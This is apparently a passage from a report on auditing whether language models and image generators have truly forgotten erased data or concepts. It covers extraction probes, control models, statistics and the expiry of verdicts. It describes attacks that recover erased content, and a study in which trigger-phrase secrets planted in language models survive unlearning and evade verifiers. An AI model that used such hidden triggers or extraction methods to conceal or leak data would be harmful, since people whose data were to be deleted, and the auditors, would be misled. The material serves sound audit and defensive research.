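No two models of the same type differed significantly (the lowest p-value was 0.509), though the counts varied widely around these averages, so the test could have missed small differences. More importantly, the probe recovered the answers from models that had never been trained on them.

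In a second, more extreme control, Chen and colleagues used the probe to elicit strings of random characters, which would almost certainly not occur in any training data. One soft token was enough to produce 150 random characters, and ten produced more than 400. A soft token in these models consists of 4,096 numbers, which is ample room for the roughly 1,000 bits in 150 random characters. The auditor also has to know the target text before searching for soft tokens that produce it, so the method is closer to supplying the text than to retrieving it from the model.

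An audit based on this probe would return "vulnerability found" even for a perfectly retrained model. That doesn't mean the unlearning methods work. Chen and colleagues note that simple paraphrases have defeated most of them, and when they reworded prompts by hand, a model altered to forget Harry Potter revealed the supposedly erased facts. A reworded question contains little or no information about the answer, so these leaks are far better evidence of failed erasure than those from soft tokens.

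### Supplying part of a picture

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) masked out part of pictures showing an erased concept and had image generators fill the gap, a task called inpainting. They tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles. A classifier found the concept in 62% to 69% of the completed pictures, compared with 78% before erasure.

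However, the classifier judged the whole picture, including the part that the researchers had supplied. Lu and colleagues report that generators altered with gradient ascent and STEREO filled in little or nothing meaningful, yet their pictures still scored 62% and 64%. Most of the score therefore seems to come from the supplied part. An audit should score only the area that the generator filled in. Lu and colleagues also did this with a separate measure of similarity to the concept, and STEREO scored clearly lower than most of the other methods.

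In another test, the original generator started a picture and the erased one finished it. The concept appeared in 3% of STEREO's pictures when the original did 5 of the 50 steps, and in 21% when it did 10. The share also depended on the erasure method. After the same 10 steps, it was 62% for a method called UCE and 3% for gradient ascent. Some of that gap may reflect damage, since gradient ascent also made the generator much worse at drawing unrelated things.

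Auditors can also start from a picture of the concept, work backwards to random-looking noise, and see whether the erased generator turns the noise back into the picture. According to *M-ErasureBench* (2025), noise obtained this way "inherently preserves concept-related information". Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, demonstrated the problem with a generator whose parameters were random. It had learned nothing, so any recovery was a false alarm. Two versions of the probe "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 48% and 60% of 50 attempts, and Taylor Swift in 86% and 88%. A corrected version reduced the rate to 0% for both concepts.

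The corrected probe is clearly better, but random parameters are a weak control. A generator that has learned to draw thousands of other faces might be able to reproduce a supplied portrait of someone it never saw, while one with random parameters can't draw anything. Ruling out that possibility would require a control that has learned everything except the concept.

### Forty recoveries against thirty-eight

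To correct for this, the auditor can run the same probe on a control model that never learned the concept but is otherwise as similar as possible, and count only the erased model's excess over the control. A retrained reference is the natural control if one exists. Both models need the same prompts, number of outputs, sampling settings and detector. If the auditor optimises a probe for the erased model, the control needs its own search with the same effort, because a probe tuned to one model may fail on another for reasons unrelated to whether either has learned the concept.

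Suppose a probe recovers Mickey Mouse in 40 of 100 outputs from the erased generator. The lower bound on the recovery rate is about 32%, so with cut-offs of 1% and 5% the verdict would be "vulnerability found". But the same probe recovers him in 38 of 100 outputs from a generator that never learned him. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.40 · 0.60/100 + 0.38 · 0.62/100) ≈ 0.069,

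or 6.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of roughly −12 to +16 points.

If the cut-offs now apply to the excess over the control, the audit is inconclusive. Erasure may have removed everything specific to Mickey Mouse, or the erased generator may still be substantially better at producing him than one that never learned him. If the erased generator had produced him 90 times instead, the interval would be about 41 to 63 points, which would clearly be a vulnerability even though the probe supplies a lot of information.

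Running the same prompts on both models can narrow the interval. Suppose 30 prompts succeed on both models, 10 only on the erased one and 8 only on the control. The totals are still 40 and 38, but comparing the results prompt by prompt gives an interval of about −6 to +10 points.

An auditor also needs more outputs to reach a verdict of no vulnerability when the probe often succeeds on the control. Even if the probe recovered the concept from both models at the same rate, near 40%, the auditor would need about 13,000 outputs from each to show that the erased model's rate is less than 1 percentage point above the control's. If the probe can never succeed on the control, 299 outputs from the erased model are enough, provided none shows the concept. A weaker probe can therefore be the better test. If a probe succeeds every time on both models, as soft tokens nearly do, no number of outputs will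 reveal a difference in success rates.

### Controls without a retrained model

An auditor who has no model that was never trained on the forgotten data can instead use invented records that the audited model never saw. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* uses invented facts of the same kind as the forgotten ones. It measures how much easier or harder each fact's text is to predict for the audited model than for the base model, then checks whether the forgotten facts still have an advantage over the invented ones. In a test on models of known status, this check rejected all 45 that still had the facts and accepted 44 of the 45 retrained references.

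The same idea applies to optimised prompts. If an auditor can make the model state a false settlement figure as easily as the true one, the probe doesn't show whether the model retained the claimant's record. For an image generator, the auditor could try to recover a cartoon character drawn for the audit.

Controls vary from one retraining to the next. When *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* repeated the retraining, the 90th-percentile shift in results for individual facts was 0.93 on a natural-log scale, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. The interval of −12 to +16 points doesn't include this variation, so an auditor who finds a small excess over a single control should check it against a second one.

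Inserted facts may also behave differently from what a model learned in its original training. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a classifier learned to recognise naturally memorised text from the internal activity of a language model with only 70 million parameters. At nearly every layer, it did no better than chance on a secret inserted by fine-tuning. The result may not hold for larger models, but it is a reason to use several kinds of control.

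### Deletion or prevention

Someone who wants to prevent harmful output can object that the control is irrelevant. A degrading picture of a singer harms her whether the generator retained her face from training or got it from a photo the user supplied. On this view, 40 recoveries in 100 are 40 failures, and the 38 from the control generator show only that it is unsafe too.

This objection is right about prevention but doesn't apply to deletion. Feng and colleagues distinguish unlearning that responds to a legal right to deletion, which aims for a model close to one trained without the data, from unlearning for safety, which aims for a model that won't produce harmful content. A developer can claim to have met either goal, and the same results can support different verdicts depending on which goal is claimed.

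| | Claim of deletion | Claim of prevention |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer asserts | The model behaves as if it never learned the concept | Users can't get the concept out of the model |
| What the auditor counts | Recoveries beyond those of the never-trained control | All recoveries |
| Verdict on 40 against 38 in 100 | Inconclusive | Vulnerability found |
| Next step | More outputs, or a probe that supplies less | Output filters, or limits on what users can submit |

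Better unlearning would do little to prevent these images, because even a generator that never learned Mickey Mouse produces him 38 times. The developer would have to block the images or stop users from uploading pictures of him.

But even for prevention, an auditor shouldn't count every probe. Soft tokens require access to the model's internals, so they are irrelevant to a model that people can reach only through a website. An attacker who already has the full target text also gains nothing by making a model repeat it. Chen and colleagues warn that part of the text may be enough for the technique to work, which would make it dangerous when used by someone who knows roughly what the developer removed. For prevention, an auditor should therefore compare what an attacker can get from the model with what they could get without it, for example from a search engine or material they already have.

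For the insurance claimant, a claim that her record was deleted can be true even if a claim that the model is safe is false. If a control model that never saw her record guesses her settlement from similar cases, the audited model may be guessing too, but its answer may hurt her just as much. The auditor should therefore state in the declared scope, before the test, whether the verdict is about deletion or safety. Otherwise a developer who advertised a model as safe could respond to a leak by pointing out that the control leaks too.

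## Whether a clean result shows that a concept is gone

A verdict of "no vulnerability" can be wrong because the auditor left out the test that would have found the concept. Xiang and colleagues tested image generators after an erasure method called STEREO was used to remove three celebrities. They first tried five probes that search for prompts able to bring a concept back, and none recovered any of the celebrities in 50 attempts each. Their own probe, TINA+, starts from a picture instead of a prompt. It recovered Taylor Swift in 94% of attempts, Adam Lambert in 64% and Elon Musk in 46%.

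Fifty attempts are too few for a clean verdict, but more attempts with the same five probes might still have missed the concept. An auditor can also miss a concept by relying on one measure of forgetting, testing a generator that no longer works, or testing before the developer trains the model further.

### Avoiding a concept or losing it

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways erasure can work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the generator towards the concept, but the generator may still be able to draw it. In destruction-based removal, the generator is unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. Someone who types "Van Gogh" and gets an ordinary landscape can't tell which has happened.

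The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept after each of the seven erasure methods tested. A learned embedding is a made-up word, stored as a list of numbers, that an automatic search fits to reference pictures of the concept. An optimised prompt consists of ordinary words or fragments found by a similar search. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised unrelated concepts that the generator should still be able to draw.

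| Erasure method | Plain prompt | Learned embedding | Optimised prompt | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
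| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 75.0% |

All seven methods look successful when tested with plain prompts. The other probes show differences between the methods, but the ranking depends on the probe. For example, RECE does nearly as well as gradient ascent against optimised prompts but far worse against learned embeddings.

The learned embeddings give the highest recovery rates for most methods, but they are not the best evidence. People also use such embeddings to teach generators concepts that the generators have never seen, so a recovery rate of 71% is weak evidence about deletion without a control model that was never trained on the concept.

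The added-noise probe is a cleaner test because it supplies no pictures and no optimised input. It uses the ordinary prompt and adds randomness after each step of image generation, so the process can move further from its usual path. Lu and colleagues ran it several times and kept the image closest to the concept, so some of the increase comes from having more tries. If they drew one image at each of their seven noise levels, seven tries alone would raise ESD-u's rate from 1.0% to about 7%, well below the observed 27.7%. For UCE, seven tries could raise the rate from 4.4% to 27%, which is more than the probe's 21.9%. The probe therefore gives good evidence that ESD-u left the concept in place, but adds little evidence about UCE.

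Even the standard DDPM sampler, which adds a moderate amount of noise at each step, gave rates of 13% for ESD-u, 20% for ESD-x and 17% for UCE. Repeated tries may again explain part of this, but a developer might still make a generator that tested clean produce the concept again by changing only the sampler, not the generator's parameters.

Lu and colleagues also tracked the images the generators produced as the erasure got stronger. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images tended to settle on one nearby concept, while the two versions of ESD produced a variety of unrelated images. They take this as further support for their distinction between destructive and avoidant methods but say it isn't absolute, since some methods look destructive under one probe and avoidant under another. The methods that best resisted the probes also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, so some of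 their apparent success may come from a general loss of the model's ability.

Avoidance may be enough for a claim of prevention, but a claim of deletion needs evidence that the generator has lost the concept.

### Inputs other than text

*M-ErasureBench* tests erasure with inputs other than words. It used each of three methods to erase ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats, then used a detector to look for the category in the resulting images. Before erasure, the generator drew the requested category 96% of the time.

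| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the original generator | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the erased generator | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting noise computed with the original generator | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Starting noise computed with the erased generator | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

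All three generators leaked in at least 15% of images from plain prompts, so none would have received a clean verdict. But Receler shows how a text-only audit can mislead. Its developers trained it against adversarial prompts, and such prompts did not change its leak rate, but an embedding learned on the erased generator raised the rate to 56%.

Like soft tokens, that attack requires access to the erased generator's parameters, whereas an embedding can be learned on the original generator without that access. Receler resisted such embeddings. For ESD and UCE, adding slight noise to the reference pictures made the embeddings much more effective, with rates of 74% and 54%. An auditor who tests only the simplest version of an attack may therefore underestimate it.

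The high numbers in the last two rows are weaker evidence than they appear, because starting noise calculated from a picture can contain the picture. In March 2026, Xiang and colleagues presented the first version of their probe, TINA, as "compelling evidence" that erasure methods merely hide concepts. They later tested TINA on a generator with random parameters and found that it had the same problem. TINA+ corrects for this by penalising routes from picture to noise that no working generator would be expected to follow.

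The next table compares TINA+ with UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for prompts and had the highest average success of the five text-based probes. The target was Van Gogh's style.

| Erasure method | UnlearnDiffAtk | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 32% | 60% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 56% | 70% |
| Ablating Concepts | 77% | 72% |
| MACE | 56% | 72% |
| SPM | 88% | 74% |
| RECE | 64% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 68% |
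| STEREO | 0% | 46% |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO nearly eliminated recovery through text, but TINA+ still often recovered the style. Xiang and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly cut the link between words and pictures. The result also held for PixArt, a generator with a different architecture. Prompts never produced the erased parachutes there, but TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50 attempts.

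Seven of the eight TINA+ rates for Van Gogh lie between 60% and 74%, although the methods differ greatly in how well they resist text inputs. One explanation is that all seven methods left the style intact. Another is that the style comes mostly from the supplied picture, since the starting noise has as many numbers as the compressed picture and could hold most of it. The control with random parameters is too weak to decide between these explanations. The results are a good reason to withhold a clean verdict that covers picture inputs, but they don't yet prove that the generators retained Van Gogh's style.

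### Forgotten by one measure, extracted by another

An auditor of a language model can make the same mistake using only text. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) planted two secrets in each of two small language models, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. One secret was in an ordinary document, and the other followed a reserved trigger phrase in other documents. They then ran one of two unlearning methods until a verifier, which checks whether a model still reproduces the content, reported both secrets forgotten.

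| Model and method | Ordinary secret still extracted | Triggered secret still extracted | Perplexity on retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, NPO | 2% | 81% | 22.5 → 28.4 |
| Pythia, GradDiff | 4% | 100% | 22.5 → 42.8 |
| Qwen, NPO | 12% | 100% | 21.3 → 21.8 |
| Qwen, GradDiff | 8% | 100% | 21.3 → 60.2 |

The unlearning had worked on the ordinary secret, which had previously been extracted 92% of the time on Pythia and 83% on Qwen. It failed on the triggered secret because the documents with the trigger were still in the material the model was supposed to retain, and training on that material preserved the route that leaked. The verifier's standard for the ordinary secret was also lenient, since a 12% extraction rate is well above the 5% upper cut-off used so far.

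This experiment requires someone who controls the training to plant a trigger, so it is more relevant to dishonest developers than honest ones. But an honest developer could have a milder version of the problem if a claimant's settlement appears in two documents and the deletion request covers only one. Searching the training data for other copies may then help more than testing thousands of extra prompts.

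No audit that Che and colleagues tried caught every kind of leak. The strongest of five common membership tests found only 8% to 23% of planted secrets of one or two tokens at a 5% false-alarm rate, while the trigger brought out all of them. With 16-token secrets, the tests found 94% to 98%. The team also built the opposite case, in which a loss-based test detected a secret perfectly but 16 guesses recovered it in only one of 16 trials.

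They also served an unaltered model with a lookup table that returned a secret whenever the trigger appeared. On every other input, the system behaved exactly like a model that had never contained the secret. Testing without the trigger therefore could not expose the secret, though an auditor who inspected the serving software might find the table.

### A model too damaged to leak

A generator that can no longer draw recognisable pictures will pass any test that only counts leaks. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, erased ten kinds of object at once from the image generator SDXL. They drew 500 images for each object and measured how often a classifier recognised it. The rate was 87% before erasure, between 64% and 78% after six of the existing methods, and zero after UCE and RECE.

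Finding no leaks in 5,000 images puts an upper bound of 0.06% on the leak rate, which would easily earn a clean verdict under the rule with two cut-offs. But both generators had collapsed. Deng and colleagues measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. FID rose from 11.9 to 37.4 for UCE and to 35.7 for RECE. The images also matched their captions much less well.

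On another generator, Flux 1.0, the same two methods kept the FID below 15, but the classifier still recognised the objects in 77% of images for UCE and 76% for RECE. The zeros on SDXL therefore don't show how well these methods erase concepts from other models, so a clean verdict has to include the name of the model tested.

Deng and colleagues' own method, AVCE, reduced the recognition rate on SDXL to 8% with an FID of 14.9. This is much better than the zeros, although 8% would still be too high for a clean verdict. They trained AVCE with signals from the kind of internal audit they later used to judge it, so its high scores on that audit are weaker evidence than its resistance to prompts.

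Other studies have also found that unlearning can damage a model's general performance. On one task, an erasure method called SDD left a generator unable to produce any images, and the researchers excluded the result. In Che and colleagues' experiment, GradDiff nearly tripled Qwen's perplexity. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) evaluated the side effects of concept erasure and concluded that existing techniques don't preserve model quality well enough.

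Before giving a clean verdict, the auditor should test that the model still works by comparing it with the original on unrelated prompts, using a limit on quality loss set in advance. The test should also include close neighbours of the erased concept, because a generator might draw landscapes well but return noise for every cartoon character. If the model fails, the verdict should be "inconclusive", with the failed usefulness test given as the reason. Even if a collapsed generator can't leak the concept today, the developer will have to repair it before anyone wants to use it, and the training that restores its drawing ability may restore the concept too.

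### Concepts that return after further training

Developers often keep training a model after unlearning, to add new material or improve its quality. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this brings erased concepts back. In one task, they erased 100 celebrities from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained it on pictures of other, randomly chosen celebrities. In another, they erased automobiles, ships and birds, then trained it on other objects. The table shows how often the erased concepts appeared when a prompt asked for them.

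| Erasure method | Celebrities, before further training | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |

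EraseDiff is the clearest case of false confidence. It would have looked almost perfectly clean on both tasks in a test with plain prompts, yet most of what it had erased came back after harmless training. Pictures of other celebrities can't teach a generator what the erased ones look like, so the knowledge must have survived in its parameters. The result is therefore stronger evidence of surviving knowledge than a recovery from a supplied picture.

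Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the other. UCE did well on one, with the figure for celebrities rising only from 0.1% to 0.4%, but in Lu and colleagues' tests it was the most vulnerable of the seven methods to learned embeddings.

With four of the seven methods, Suriyakumar and colleagues found that an erased concept sometimes also returned in response to prompts that didn't mention it. In one case, a prompt for an airplane produced an automobile, which the developer was supposed to have erased. An auditor should therefore look for the erased concept in images from unrelated prompts too.

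They also proved that, in a simplified linear generator, an erased concept always at least partly returns when the changes made by later training overlap with the directions in which the model represented it. The proof doesn't establish how large the return would be in a real generator, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to badly designed methods.

More recent studies mostly use training intended to revive the concept. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that concepts erased with UCE and ESD came back in high quality after light training of this kind. This matters for models that anyone can download and modify. But training aimed at a concept may also teach it again, so these results show less about what the model had retained than the experiment with unrelated celebrities does.

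### How long a clean verdict lasts

These results imply that a clean verdict should lapse whenever anyone changes the model's parameters. The size of the change is a poor guide to whether the concept will return, since harmless training on other celebrities reversed most of EraseDiff's erasure. Changes to the sampler, the permitted inputs or the software around the model should also end the verdict if they fall outside the declared scope.

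A quick check after each update can catch a large reversal without the work of a full audit. If erased celebrities reappear in 39% of images, as they did with MACE, a check of ten images will miss them less than 1% of the time. If they reappear in only 5%, the auditor needs 59 images for a 95% chance of catching it. A quick check can show that the old verdict no longer holds, but it can't renew a verdict of "no leakage above 1%", which still takes at least 299 clean outputs.

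An auditor can also check whether later training might bring the concept back, by training a copy of the model on harmless material and testing both versions. This would have exposed the weakness in EraseDiff immediately. If the concept does not return, the auditor could report that result along with the amount of training and the material used, although different material might still bring it back.

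A verdict on an unchanged model needs an expiry date too, because researchers keep finding new probes. Xiang and colleagues published TINA in March 2026 and a substantially revised version in August. The experiments don't show how long a verdict stays valid, so a limit of six or twelve months would be a convention, like many of the cut-offs. At expiry, the auditor should check whether new probes apply to the declared scope and repeat the test if they do.

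If the developer lets people download the model, the verdict can cover only the model as released. Anyone could bring the concept back by training a copy further, and the developer might never find out.

### What a wrong clean verdict does

All the reversals described here took place in experiments. They show that a concept can seem absent in one test and reappear in another, and that harmless training can bring it back. The studies do not document the consequences expected for developers, regulators and the people whose data leak.

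One expected consequence of a wrong clean verdict is that the developer removes other safeguards. Suppose a generator leaks the concept in 2% of its outputs and a filter blocks 95% of those leaks, so users see a leak in 0.1% of outputs. If the developer trusts the verdict and switches off the filter, users will see 20 times as many leaks as they would have without the audit.

People may also stop looking for the concept after a clean result. A false alarm tends to get corrected, because the developer has a reason to dispute it and the access to run more tests. Hardly anyone has both after a false clean verdict, since the developer is satisfied, the regulator closes the case, and the claimant, who has the most to lose, usually can't inspect the model. Suriyakumar and colleagues also warn that people who adapt a supposedly safe model could unknowingly bring back unwanted content.

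If the test missed the insurance claimant's record, the developer may still tell her that her data are gone, and she then has no reason to complain or ask for a stronger remedy. If a regulator also concludes from the verdict that the model is anonymous, the GDPR might no longer cover the model's operation, and she would then lose her right to demand erasure.

Auditors can still issue clean verdicts, since a developer who has removed a concept properly needs a way to show it. But there is good reason to require more evidence for a clean verdict than for an inconclusive one, and to keep filters in place wherever a single leak would do serious harm.

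### Wording a clean verdict

For a generator that is supposed to have unlearned Mickey Mouse, a clean verdict might read:

> Version 4.2 of the generator shows Mickey Mouse in less than 1% of images made from typed prompts, as tested on 12 January 2027. The auditor used the public website at its default settings and generated one image for each of 3,000 prompts chosen at random from the registered list. Two reviewers checked every image and found him in three, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.26%. This verdict does not cover uploaded pictures, learned embeddings or retrained copies. It expires on 12 July 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model's parameters or default settings.

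The detector is a pair of human reviewers, so the bound is valid only if they recognised Mickey Mouse whenever he appeared. The full audit report would give the evidence for that and the results of the usefulness test. This wording is a claim about prevention. To claim deletion, an auditor would have to report how far the rate exceeds that of a control model that never learned Mickey Mouse, and would need to use more kinds of probe.

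One objection is that hardly anyone will read all this. The developer will advertise the generator as "independently tested, no Mickey Mouse", and a journalist may repeat the claim.

The auditor can at least write the verdict so that it stays true when shortened. The first sentence of the example is true on its own because it gives the version, the input, the limit and the date. If it had said only "No vulnerability found" and left the rest to a footnote, the shortened version would have covered uploaded pictures, which nobody tested. An auditor can check for this before publication by showing the verdict to a few people outside the field and asking whether it covers uploaded pictures.

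Careful wording won't stop a developer who wants to mislead, so the auditor can also require accurate quotation and keep a public register that marks each verdict as current or expired. Refusing to issue clean verdicts wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer could still say that an independent audit found no leaks, without giving any limit, scope or expiry date.

The claimant needs a different text that includes the qualification in the main message. If 3,000 questions about her claim produced no leak, the developer could write: "We asked the current model about your claim 3,000 times, and it did not reveal your settlement. We cannot rule out that the model still contains it. We will test again whenever we change the model."
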